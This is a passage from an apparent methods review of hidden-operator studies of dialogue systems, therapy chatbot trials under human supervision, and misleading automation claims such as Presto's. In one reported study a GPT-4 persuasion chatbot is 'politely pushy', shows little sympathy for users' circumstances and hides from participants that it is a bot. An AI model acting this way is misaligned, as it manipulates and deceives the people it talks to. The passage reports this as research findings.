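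| Show the operator simulated errors | The recogniser doesn't exist yet, or its error rate is unknown | The errors may be unrealistic |
| Measure operators' errors and agreement | The results depend on a few people's judgement | Operators can agree and be wrong |
| Record the machine's proposals and score them blind | The machine can propose replies but isn't safe to run alone | Misses what would have happened next |

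### Simulated recognition errors

Skantze, in *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, put a real speech recogniser between the user and the operator, so the operator had to work with its mistakes. The operators seldom said that they had not understood, and tended instead to ask a question about the task, such as whether the user could see a wooden house in front of them. According to a later summary by Passonneau and others, the recogniser got 43% of words wrong, yet the operators signalled a problem only 5% of the time. A count of visible breakdowns would have made the recogniser look far better than it was.

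Simulated errors give researchers more control, because they can raise or lower the error rate without building a speech recogniser. *A Framework for Dialogue Data Collection with a Simulated ASR Channel*, by Stuttle, Williams and Young, describes a set-up in which the user believes that a recogniser is listening, but a hidden typist transcribes each utterance. A program then replaces some words with others that sound similar and form plausible sequences, and the operator reads the result. The typist usually needs a few seconds and the program one or two, so the delay is plausible for a system of that period.

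The kind of error matters as well as the number. Stuttle and colleagues tested their sound-based program on enquiries about air travel, along with a cruder one that changed words at random. At the same word error rate, random errors destroyed more of the meaning than a real recogniser's errors did. The sound-based program came much closer to the real recogniser, though its errors were slightly too easy. Some sound-alike errors hardly restrict a person, because anyone who reads "weigh two" aloud will hear "way to". A team that simulates errors should therefore compare a sample with a real recogniser's output before trusting the results.

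Williams and Young used this set-up in *Characterizing Task-Oriented Dialog using a Simulated ASR Channel* for 144 conversations in which people asked for help with tasks such as finding a hotel in an invented town. The operators could say whatever they liked, as in the transcript-only condition of Levin and Passonneau's plan.

| Word error rate per turn | Conversations | Operators | Completed within the time limit |
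|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 2 | 83% |
| 32% | 48 | 4 | 83% |
| 46% | 48 | 4 | 77% |
| 63% | 24 | 2 | 42% |

Operators with a perfect transcript had nearly the equivalent of full hearing, missing only tone of voice and hesitation. Operators who lost a third of the words did not do measurably worse, but those who lost nearly two-thirds scored 41 points lower. Any figure for the value of hearing therefore applies only to a particular error rate. It also depends on the task, because tone matters much less for finding a hotel than for noticing that someone is frightened. The exact figures are uncertain because different operators worked at each error rate, with only two at the highest.

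The best way to recover from a misheard sentence also changed with the error rate. At 46%, asking a question about the task led to full understanding more often than trying to repair the sentence, but at 63% it led to more misunderstandings that the operator didn't notice. A program that copied the operators' habits at the lower error rate could do badly in a noisier place.

### How much operators differ

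All these methods estimate the share of particular operators, and operators can differ greatly. In *Learning about Voice Search for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Passonneau, Epstein and colleagues measured this variation with seven students, who took turns as caller and operator over 4,172 requests. The caller asked for one book by title. The operator read a transcript with about 70% of its words wrong, searched the catalogue and saw a list of likely matches. For the transcript "roll dwell", the list was *Cromwell*, *Robert Lowell* and *Road to Wealth*, the last of which was correct. The operator could offer a title, ask a question or give up.

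| | Correct overall | Noticed when the right title was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Best operator | 85.5% | 64% |
| Second-best operator | 81.3% | 43% |
| Weakest operator | 69.5% | 3% |
| Simple rule: always offer the first title | 65.2% | 0% |

The best operator's judgement added 20 points over the simple rule, while the weakest operator's added only 4. A team with a single operator could have reported either figure as "the value of human judgement". In the later telephone experiments, the team trained nine volunteers, kept the six who seemed most adept and motivated, and used the best two to teach the software. This selection is sensible for teaching software, but those operators were probably better than average.

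*What You Did and Didn't Mean*, by Ligorio, Epstein and colleagues, analysed the same experiment and found that when the right title was on the list, operators picked it 95% of the time. When it was missing, they asked a question only 22% of the time and usually offered a wrong title. An average success rate would have hidden this difference. In a system that responds to distress, failing to notice that no available reply is suitable could be the most dangerous error.

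Only two of the 54 experiments in Riek's review measured operator error. This was easy in the library because each caller had a printed list of titles, so every choice was right or wrong. Open conversation rarely has a single right reply, but researchers can at least check whether operators agree by playing the same recorded moments to two operators separately and comparing the actions they choose.

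Raw agreement can be misleading when one action is very common. Suppose two operators each offer a title 85% of the time and ask a question 15% of the time, and they make the same choice in 80% of cases. If they had chosen independently at those rates, they would still have agreed in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

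Corrected for chance, the two operators' agreement is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. They were therefore quite inconsistent, despite agreeing 80% of the time. Even high agreement would not show that they were right. Five of the seven library operators noticed a missing title no more than 20% of the time, so they would often have agreed to offer a title when they should have asked a question.

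### Scoring the machine's own proposals

If the machine can already produce replies, researchers can record what it would have done at every turn while the operator runs the session and the user sees only the operator's replies. This is particularly useful for therapy systems, where showing users the machine's raw replies might be unsafe. The operated version of CheckItOut used part of this method, recording the software's interpretation of each utterance and hiding it from the operators.

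Afterwards, raters compare the machine's proposal with the operator's reply without knowing which is which. Good blinding takes some care:

- The machine should produce its proposal from its own transcript. Giving it a corrected one would put human hearing back in.
- The operator shouldn't see the proposal, because people may accept a mediocre suggestion that they would not have chosen themselves.
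- Both replies should appear in the same format and in random order, without typing errors or delays that identify the person.
- Raters should see the conversation only up to that point. The user's next remark answers the operator's reply, so it would give away which reply the user received.
- Raters should record serious errors separately from general quality, since a small average difference can hide a few dangerous replies.

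A supervised system can't hide the software's proposals from the operator, who has to approve them. Recording the proposals is still valuable, because the rejected ones show some of the mistakes the software would have made on its own. Blind raters should also score a sample of the accepted proposals, because a tired or polite operator may let poor replies through.

### What single turns miss

Every proposal scored this way comes from a conversation that the operator has kept on course. If the machine ran alone, it would have to continue from its own earlier replies, including the bad ones.

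In an invented example, a machine gives a good reply 90% of the time if its previous reply was good but only 40% of the time if it was bad. With a skilled operator, nearly every turn follows a good reply, so blind scoring finds that about 90% of the machine's proposals are good. If the machine runs alone, its long-run share of good replies, *s*, has to satisfy

**s = 0.9 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s)**

which gives *s* = 0.8. The machine would make twice as many bad replies as the scoring suggested, although every individual score was accurate.

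Users may do little to stop the errors from spreading. In Williams and Young's study, when an operator misunderstood something without noticing, users explicitly objected in at most about a fifth of cases. They usually asked for something else, and the conversation continued from a false assumption. Levin and Passonneau point out that a misunderstanding may come to light much later or never. Suppose a companion mistakes "my sister's gone" for news of a holiday. Its cheerful reply would score badly, but the operated session would not include the next four questions about the holiday or the user's decision to stop talking.

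Judging a machine by single turns can also make it look worse than it is. CheckItOut's callers had a set phrase for rejecting a wrong book, so one bad offer might delay the call by only a few seconds.

Blind scoring also ignores how long operators take. In the single-request experiment, operators had no time limit and took about 46 seconds per request on average. The full telephone calls required the same slow reading and clicking but had a six-minute limit, and most callers ran out of time. Blind scoring is therefore best for finding faults and comparing versions of the software. To learn how whole conversations turn out, a team has to remove the operator and let the machine deal with its own mistakes.

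### Language models as stand-in operators

A language model can now do much of what a hidden person used to do. In *On LLM Wizards*, Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to stand in for a specialised chatbot, not yet built, that would persuade people to buy electric cars. They first generated 131 conversations, on electric cars and other subjects, in which GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the user. They checked these for abusive language, repetition and readability, chose the settings that worked best, and then had 56 people chat with the model about electric cars.

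The rehearsal caught gross faults. Turning up one setting to make the replies more varied made the text almost unreadable, and this was found before any participant saw it. But the simulated users distorted the results. During simulated conversations, the model's successive messages became steadily more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.53 to 0.66 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, whereas similarity stayed roughly stable in conversations with people.

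Two experts who read the conversations with people found more serious faults. The model was "politely pushy" with people who clearly didn't want an electric car. It responded as if they could charge a car at home overnight, and it showed little sympathy when they said they couldn't afford one. The simulated stage had exaggerated one problem and failed to reveal two others, so it can't replace a trial with people.

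Participants still rated their rapport with the model at 4.40 out of 5. However, the study had no human operator for comparison, so it can't show whether a person would have drawn the same reactions. The deception was also the reverse of the usual one. The team told participants that they would talk to "Jamie", and the model hid that it was a bot, though many guessed because it typed faster than a person could.

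The main advantage of a model over a human operator is that researchers can record its instructions exactly and keep them the same for every participant. The model doesn't get tired or make up a new rule halfway through the study, as the operator of the robot vacuum cleaner did with the word "move". Researchers can also replay one saved moment a hundred times and count how often the model's choice changes, which would be tedious to do with a human operator.

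This repeatability has limits. Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2023), in *Scarecrows in Oz*, warn that the same model can give very different results from one run to the next, and that its behaviour can change between versions in ways nobody outside the company that makes it can explain. They call a model that temporarily fills in for a missing part of a robot a "Scarecrow", after the brainless character in the Oz story. They accept that Scarecrows can be useful, as hidden operators are, but argue that a model is so easy to add that it obscures how far the robot may be from practical use.

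A stand-in model also makes the missing software harder to notice. A paper can truthfully report that no person controlled the robot, even though a large commercial model did the understanding and the finished product will use something smaller. The result describes the robot together with the stand-in. This is not a problem if the product will run the same model, version and instructions, because the model is then part of the unassisted system, as GPT-4o mini was in the museum guide Alter-Ego. Otherwise, researchers can restrict the model as they would a person, by giving it only the transcript and list of actions that the product will have.

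Williams and colleagues ask authors to report exactly which model they used and why, how they prompted it, what ethical risks it brought, and whether it is a temporary stand-in or a permanent part of the system. If it is temporary, the paper should explain what would have to replace it. That explanation is the most useful item for judging a result, and hidden-operator studies would benefit from including it too.

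Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction*. They argue that reports on hidden operators were mainly for other researchers, whereas robots with language models are also meant for use outside the laboratory. Engineers therefore need to know about a model's inputs and known failures. People who buy or use the robot, such as hospital staff choosing a companion robot, can do little with a prompt printed in an appendix and need to know how the model affects the robot's behaviour.

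Researchers who run the model on their own computer can keep an exact copy of it, which solves part of the version problem. *SRWToolkit* (Nilgar, Van Laerhoven and Kinoti, 2025) presents free software that runs models locally for on-screen robot characters and saves the prompts, the user's messages and the model's replies. Eleven people tried it and generally rated it well, but the study didn't compare the model with a human operator. The toolkit also sends recorded speech to Google's online service for transcription, so the transcripts the model receives could change between studies even if the model stayed the same.

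## Reading therapy chatbot trials that had human supervision

A therapy chatbot based on a language model writes its own replies, so researchers testing one rarely need a hidden operator to write them. They do need staff to look after the participants, many of whom are ill. The staff may read the conversations, correct bad advice and contact anyone who mentions suicide. How far the results apply to the chatbot alone depends on what the staff did and which outcome the trial measured.

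### Four kinds of help

| Help from people | What it can raise | What it affects less |
|---|---|---|
| Approving messages before users see them | Ratings, trust, symptom improvement and safety | Use, except through better replies |
| Correcting messages afterwards | Safety, if the correction arrives in time | Average symptom improvement |
| Contacting people at risk | Safety, and the number who stay in the study | Average symptom improvement, if few people need contact |
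| Encouragement from being in a study | Use and completion, and through them symptom improvement | Quality of the replies |

People have the most influence when they approve each reply, because they can change or block it. Koko, an online service where people offer each other emotional support, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-3. The model drafted replies, and human supporters decided whether to send or edit them. In January 2023, Koko's co-founder Rob Morris said the service had helped about 4,000 people this way. According to Morris, recipients rated these messages higher than ones people had written alone, and response times fell by half. He also said that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped to write them, and Koko withdrew the feature. Critics objected that the recipients had not given proper consent.

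The high ratings apply only to drafts that a supporter chose to send. Nobody rated the discarded ones, so the ratings can't show how GPT-3 would have done without the supporters. The replies were faster than ones people wrote from scratch, but software that sent its drafts without approval would have been faster still.

When a supervisor corrects a chatbot's message after the user has read it, the user may already have acted on bad advice about a medicine, although a prompt call could still limit the harm. Contacting a person in crisis could save a life but barely change the average symptom score of a hundred participants.

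Encouragement is easy to overlook because it doesn't require anyone to intervene in the conversation. Participants have agreed to use the chatbot and know that researchers will ask about it later. They may also receive reminders, payment or course credit. They are likely to use the chatbot more than an ordinary customer would, and may benefit more as a result.

### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing Therabot, a text-based chatbot for phones, since 2019. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Therabot used two language models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, further trained on therapy conversations that experts had selected. A separate model checked for signs of a crisis. If it found any, the app offered a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

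Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults through online advertisements. All had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. Of those offered Therabot, 95% used it. They sent an average of 260 messages each and spent about six hours with it.

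National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a detailed review of the paper, gives the main results:

| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score, Therabot | 6.13 | 7.93 |
| Average fall in depression score, waiting list | 2.63 | 4.22 |
| Therabot's advantage in depression score | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Therabot's advantage in anxiety (d) | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
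| Therabot's advantage in weight concerns (d) | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

The depression score comes from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Researchers usually count a fall of five points as meaningful to the patient. The d values are in standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally large. The brackets give 95% ranges.

The comparison with the waiting list matters more than the headline figure. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. But over eight weeks, people on the waiting list improved just over half as much as the Therabot group, so about half of that drop would probably have happened without the chatbot. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many then improve anyway.

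The remaining effect is still large for a chatbot. A meta-analysis by Zhong and colleagues (2024), which *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites, pooled 18 trials with 3,477 participants. The average advantage was only 0.26 standard deviations for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. It peaked at around eight weeks, the time of Therabot's final measurement, and there was no substantial effect at three months. Therabot may have done better because its language models could hold an open conversation, or because its participants had more severe symptoms to begin with. Human supervision may also have contributed, so it matters what the staff did.

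### Before or after sending

Accounts of the supervision differ. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, personally monitored all messages during the trial. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe clinicians supervising every response in a "human-in-the-loop" arrangement, which many readers would take to mean that a clinician approved each message before it was sent. The trial's registration, reproduced in Dartmouth Health's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, doesn't resolve the difference because it describes the chatbot group only as having access to the app and using it daily.

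The National Elf Service's summary of the paper's methods gives the most specific account. Trained staff reviewed all of Therabot's responses after it had sent them ("post-transmission") and contacted participants to correct any inappropriate ones. The paper's abstract fits this account because it reports 13 corrections, which would have been unnecessary if participants had never received the messages. The other accounts are compatible with this, since neither states that anyone approved messages beforehand.

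This makes the trial much better evidence about the software, because participants read its own words as soon as it produced them. If staff had approved every reply, participants would have seen only what a clinician considered suitable, and the symptom results would have depended on the clinician's judgement as much as on Therabot. The replies would also have been slower, especially in the middle of the night, when the researchers noticed that use sometimes rose. Ellie's human-operated sessions, by contrast, give hardly any direct evidence about how well software could choose what to say.

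Because the review came after the replies were sent, the 13 bad replies that were corrected had already reached people with a mental illness. At least some of them gave medical advice that the chatbot should not have given. Nobody would have received these replies if each one had needed approval first.

Staff who review messages afterwards can still affect the results by contacting participants. Participants had also agreed to the monitoring, according to MedPath, so they knew that a person might read what they wrote. Some may have felt safer and taken the conversations more seriously, while others may have withheld things they would have told a private app. The waiting-list group had no chatbot conversations to monitor, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of monitoring.

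### What 28 interventions would mean for 100,000 users

In a group of 106 people, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and made the 13 corrections. At the same rates, a service with 100,000 users would need about 14,000 safety contacts and 12,000 corrections.

| | In the trial | Per 100,000 users | 95% range per 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
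| Safety interventions | 15 | 14,151 | 7,900 to 23,300 |
| Corrections | 13 | 12,264 | 6,500 to 21,000 |

The ranges treat each intervention as a separate chance event. If a few participants accounted for several each, the true uncertainty is wider.

Over the trial's eight weeks, this comes to roughly 470 contacts a day. Finding the cases would take far more work than dealing with them. At 260 messages per person, 100,000 users would send 26 million messages and receive about as many replies. At ten seconds per reply, reviewing them would take some 72,000 hours, so the service would need about 225 full-time reviewers just to read. Olisaeloka and colleagues reasonably conclude that reviewing every interaction by hand is unlikely to work at scale.

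The actual numbers could be higher, because the trial excluded people under treatment for active suicidality and people with bipolar disorder or active psychosis, whom a public app can't easily keep out. They could also be lower, because an app for general wellbeing would attract many people with milder problems than the trial's participants, and most of them would probably use it less.

The trial cannot show what would have happened without the 15 safety interventions. Some of the participants who received them might have pressed the crisis button or called a friend, and others might have come to serious harm. Staff could have prevented anywhere from none to 15 harms. Estimating the number would require another group that used Therabot under a different level of supervision, and the trial had only one chatbot group.

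It would help to know how many of the 15 cases Therabot's own crisis detector flagged. If it caught all of them, software alone could have found the people who needed help, though someone would still have had to provide it. If it missed five, a product that relied on the detector would not have got help to those five people. A team that reads every conversation is unusually well placed to publish this figure, because it can check the conversations the detector didn't flag.

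Staff probably corrected only replies bad enough to justify contacting someone, so the 13 corrections are not a count of poor replies either. According to Jacobson, over 90% of an earlier version's replies were consistent with good therapeutic practice in an evaluation more than two years before the trial's results came out. If the trial version had still been at 90% and had sent one reply to each of the participants' roughly 27,600 messages, about 2,800 replies would have fallen short. Therabot had presumably improved by then, but probably not enough to explain the gap between 2,800 and 13. A dull or slightly misguided reply could have gone uncorrected.

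In Dartmouth's announcement, Michael Heinz, the first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". He added that a study team must be able to step in, possibly at once, if a patient is in danger or the software responds badly. Jacobson said that the field needs "diligent oversight" and that providing it set the team apart. In Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), he argued that carefully built and tested AI could not replace in-person care but could reach the many people who don't receive it.

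Short descriptions of the trial often omit this qualification. The same 2026 article describes it as a test of the efficacy and safety of "AI-delivered psychotherapy". Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reported that the trial showed the potential of such chatbots as a safe treatment. "Efficacy" is fairly accurate because the software did write the replies, but "safety" is much harder to justify because the trial's safety record is for a chatbot with staff reading everything it sent.

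### Could so few corrections explain the benefit?

A defender of the trial could rightly reply that the direct effect of 28 interventions among 106 people can hardly account for such large improvements. As a rough calculation, the trial had 142 participants with depression, so about 71 of them would have had the chatbot. An average advantage of 3.5 points across 71 people is about 250 points in total. Even if all 28 interventions went to different people in this group, the assumption most favourable to the sceptic, each would have had to lower a person's score by about nine points to produce that total. That is more than the average user's entire improvement over eight weeks.

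Two other details support the defender. Only seven people withdrew, so staff can't have produced the result by keeping large numbers of dissatisfied users in the trial. The researchers also tried to keep their contact with the two groups equal, so attention from the study team is less likely to explain the whole difference.

The reply doesn't work for safety, because safety results can depend on a handful of participants. If the 15 safety interventions involved 15 different people, staff stepped in for one participant in seven.

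Research on older digital therapy gives some idea of how much routine human support helps. Many programmes teach cognitive behavioural therapy through online lessons and exercises. In guided versions, a therapist or trained supporter sends feedback and encouragement, often in brief messages, while in unguided versions people work alone.

*The impact of guidance on Internet-based mental health interventions* (Baumeister and colleagues, 2014) pooled trials that directly compared guided and unguided programmes. Guided users' symptoms improved by about 0.27 standard deviations more than unguided users' symptoms, and guided users had nearly three times the odds of completing the programme. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki and colleagues, 2021), a larger analysis, used individual records from 39 trials. Guided users ended treatment with PHQ-9 scores 0.8 points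 lower on average than unguided users (95% range 0.2 to 1.4), but there was no longer a clear difference after six or twelve months.

Therabot users improved by 3.5 points more than people on the waiting list, on the same questionnaire. If Therabot's staff had contributed as much as full guidance does, they would account for a little under a quarter of that difference, or 40% at the top of the range. They probably contributed less, because they mostly read conversations and seldom wrote to participants. The comparison is loose, since online lessons are a different treatment and a chatbot may already provide some of the encouragement that a human guide would. Even so, it suggests that most of the short-term effect on depression came from something other than human support.

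The 0.8 points do not apply to every programme that involves staff, because some give them a much larger part in the treatment. Palmer, Marshall and colleagues (2025) reported in *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* that a programme combining AI with human support was about as effective as care from people. This result supports offering the combination, but it does not show how well the software would work without the human support.

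### Use in trials and in ordinary life

Being in a trial can increase use even of unguided programmes, where no human writes replies to users. *Is There a Trial Bias Impacting User Engagement with Unguided e-Mental Health Interventions?* (Baumel, Edan and Kane, 2019) compared use of the same programmes in published trials and in ordinary life. Use was about four times as high in the trials.

Therabot was not among those programmes, so the figure is only a guide to what might happen if the public could download it. Dividing Therabot's average use by four gives 65 messages instead of 260, and an hour and a half instead of six hours. If the benefit shrank in proportion, the advantage in depression scores would fall from 3.5 points to about 0.9. That may be too pessimistic, because some people stop using an app once they feel better. The estimate of 14,000 safety contacts per 100,000 users might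 also fall to around 3,500, unless the people at greatest risk were the ones who kept using it.

Some of the encouragement participants received came from Therabot's automatic daily prompts, which a commercial version could also send. The prompts stopped after four weeks, which allows a limited test of how much they mattered. Over the next four weeks, the difference between the groups hardly changed, going from 3.50 points to 3.71. The benefit therefore lasted at least four weeks without prompts, though participants still had access to the chatbot and knew that another questionnaire was coming.

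Encouragement was stronger in the largest recent trial, which tested a chatbot called Kai on Israeli students with mild to moderate distress. The invitation, Reichman University's *Participant Information Sheet*, offered course credit for taking part and recommended using Kai at least three times a week. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants used it about three times a week and that 61% were still active after 12 weeks. The lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, took this as a sign that they had made it part of their emotional routines. Some surely had, but average use matched the researchers' recommendation, so it is weak evidence of what students would do if they found the app on their own.

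Encouragement doesn't always get participants to finish a program. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) emailed participants twice a week for three weeks. Only 39% of those with the therapy chatbot completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of those told to talk to ordinary ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also had to confirm each week that they had done the task, which may have raised their completion rate.

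### Supervision in other recent trials

Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of generative chatbots. Most reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot, and only a few had people watching over the conversations. In one of those few, trained counsellors supervised VCounselor in real time. In another, clinicians monitored Limbic Care, which patients used alongside group therapy in Britain's National Health Service.

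Two further studies had an intermediate level of supervision. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which software raised alerts for staff to review. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports a two-week trial in which 160 adults used Woebot, an established therapy chatbot. Half used a version with generative AI, and the rest used the older, rule-based version.

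| Study | Who or what watched the conversations | What happened if someone seemed at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues, Therabot | Staff read every reply after it was sent | The app offered a crisis button, and staff intervened 15 times |
| Kai, 12-week student trial | Software looked for signs of distress, and the protocol included weekly checks | Alerts went to a human team available day and night |
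| Wellness chatbot pilot | Software raised alerts for 8% of participants | Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none required them to contact the user |
| Woebot with generative AI | Software filtered messages in both directions, and the team recorded adverse events | Software directed users to helplines |
| Kuta and colleagues, therapy chatbot | Software only; no live monitoring described | Software directed users to helplines |
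| Kuta and colleagues, ChatGPT | No live monitoring described | The team relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards |

The Woebot trial is well designed for the narrower question of what difference generative AI makes. As in the L2TOR lessons, human help should have affected both groups about equally, so any difference between them is mainly due to the generative AI. The filters are part of the software, so a company that kept them in its product could fairly count them as part of the unassisted system. But the trial doesn't show how well either version would work without the study team.

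The results for the chatbot Kai need a more careful reading. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 students to Kai, weekly group therapy with a psychologist or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety, scored from 0 to 21, had fallen 2.17 points more with Kai than with group therapy and 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. Depression had fallen 1.99 points more with Kai than on the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

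Group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety in this trial, so outperforming it was easy. The comparison with the waiting list is stronger evidence, and it is fairly precise because the trial was large.

Kai had human backup throughout. Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), the trial's protocol, provided for a psychologist on call and for immediate escalation if a student expressed suicidal thoughts. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes the platform as a "hybrid model" whose software alerts a human team to signs of acute distress. An earlier study of the same platform, *Adolescents’ Well-being While Using a Mobile Artificial Intelligence–Powered Acceptance Commitment Therapy Tool*, reports that when Kai detected that a user was in distress, the bot switched off and a trained person took over the conversation.

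If the student trial worked in the same way, a person conducted some of its hardest conversations. A takeover would then be closer to operating the chatbot than to correcting it afterwards, and readers would need to know the number of takeovers to judge the software. Ten takeovers among 336 students could hardly explain the average fall in anxiety, but several hundred might. Shoshani, who is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, doesn't present it as able to work alone. She told Dolan that effective digital support needs clinical professionals who monitor the AI constantly and can connect users with human crisis teams.

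Students who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, which makes that human team more important. This change may be harmless, or even welcome, when a person is ready to take over. But if another company offered a similar chatbot without such a team, some users might turn away from human help and have nobody to notice when they needed it.

The trial by Kuta and colleagues comes closest to testing an unassisted system. It compared 44 people with a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, 60 with ChatGPT and 43 with neither. After three weeks, both chatbot groups had lower scores than the third group on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on a second depression questionnaire, anxiety or wellbeing, and ChatMind did not outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

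These effects are smaller than Therabot's, but the lack of supervision is only one possible reason. Kuta's participants came from the general population and were not being treated for any psychiatric condition, so many had less room to improve. Their trial was also shorter. The result is mainly useful for showing that people can report less depression after talking to a chatbot when no one is monitoring the conversation. But participants received instructions and regular reminders, so the study can't show what happens when someone downloads the app on their own.

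The ChatMind trial's safety result is much weaker. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents or adverse events, but nobody read the conversations, so the team would have learned of most problems only if a participant told them. Therabot's trial recorded 28 interventions, but that doesn't show that ChatMind was safer, because the Therabot team looked at every reply and a team that looks harder will find more. Olisaeloka and colleagues found formal monitoring of adverse events in only two of their 21 studies, and they think most crises and failures in the others probably went undetected.

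They suggest a compromise for larger services, in which software screens every conversation and people review only the risky ones. Staff in the wellness chatbot pilot dealt with every alert within two hours, which shows that this can be manageable. But none of those alerts led to contact with a user, so the team learned about false alarms but not about missed cases. To find missed cases, staff would also have to read a random sample of the conversations that raised no alert. This is worth the effort because a chatbot can fail to respond properly to a suicidal user. When researchers sent simulated suicidal messages to HopeBot, a depression-screening chatbot in the same review, it replied with general reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care.

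## Judging companion products and demonstrations

Someone choosing a companion app or robot usually has less evidence than a reader of a clinical trial. A care-home manager may have watched a lively demonstration, heard a company's success rate and read that people benefit from confiding in chatbots. A hidden person could have contributed to any of these. A buyer rarely has enough information for a full inventory of who did what, but can start with four questions.

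| Question | What a useful answer includes | What a vague answer can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Who was operating? | Everyone who could listen, type, steer or correct, including contractors | People in another building or another country |
| For what share of the time? | Interventions by anyone, as a share of all tasks or conversations, for each version | An old version in which people did everything |
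| Did the company tell viewers? | The exact wording, and when viewers heard or saw it | A notice that nobody read, or one that came afterwards |
| Did anyone cut the failures? | The number of attempts, and what happened in each | A single success chosen from many attempts |

A live audience will notice if a robot drops a cup, but may not notice the person steering its arm. A recorded video can hide both the mistake and the operator. Even without an operator, choosing which attempt to show can make weak software look reliable. Suppose a robot clears a table without help in 30% of attempts, and its makers film ten. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. They could then show a successful attempt uncut and truthfully state that nobody was operating the robot.

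### Presto's 95%

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, which took orders at drive-through restaurants. That is a much simpler job than being a companion, but the public record of the human work behind it is unusually clear. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, ordered Presto not to repeat its violations of securities law. The order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), describes how the system worked.

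From September 2022, Presto installed units that ran on its own technology. Software turned the customer's speech into text, and human agents in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered the order. Software then read a confirmation back to the customer. The system could not process any order without the agents. Yet in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that its product eliminated human order taking.

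Presto also told investors in January 2023 that its "non-intervention" rate was consistently above 95%. The figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by the agents. If it had counted both, the rate for Presto's own technology would have been zero. A restaurant owner might still find the narrower figure useful for knowing how often staff have to stop and help, but it doesn't measure how much the software could do alone.

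Some executives saw the problem at the time, and one objected in January 2023 that Presto was advertising its accuracy without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

In June 2023, Presto began to pilot a more advanced version, which needed an agent for about 70% of orders. In November 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto disclosed that "over 70%" of its orders required an agent. Four weeks later it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants in the pilot. Most of the others still needed an agent for every order. A buyer should therefore ask which version and which sites a percentage covers, even when a company volunteers it.

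A seller may not know how much human work lies behind its own product. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto used Hi Auto's figures to report "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% for these units, but it had not verified the figures and did not understand in detail how much human work lay behind them. The same could happen to a companion company that builds its product on another company's service.

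Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine after considering the company's finances, cooperation and corrections. The case was about misleading investors, so it doesn't establish what a company must tell people who talk to its machine.

### When a person plays the chatbot

Research on companions can mislead buyers too. In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner published an influential experiment on whether people benefit from telling a chatbot about their feelings. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, a paper on the ethics of the companion app Replika, 98 people took part through an online chat platform. The researchers asked some to discuss a worry and their feelings about it, and others to describe their schedule for the day. In each group, they told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that their partner was a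 person.

Every chat partner in the study was a person, including the supposed chatbots. Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that chatbots of the time could not give good, specific replies to emotional disclosures. Participants who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood than those who talked about their schedules, and they felt warmer towards their partner. The team found the same benefits whether participants thought they were talking to a person or a chatbot, and participants disclosed just as much to either.

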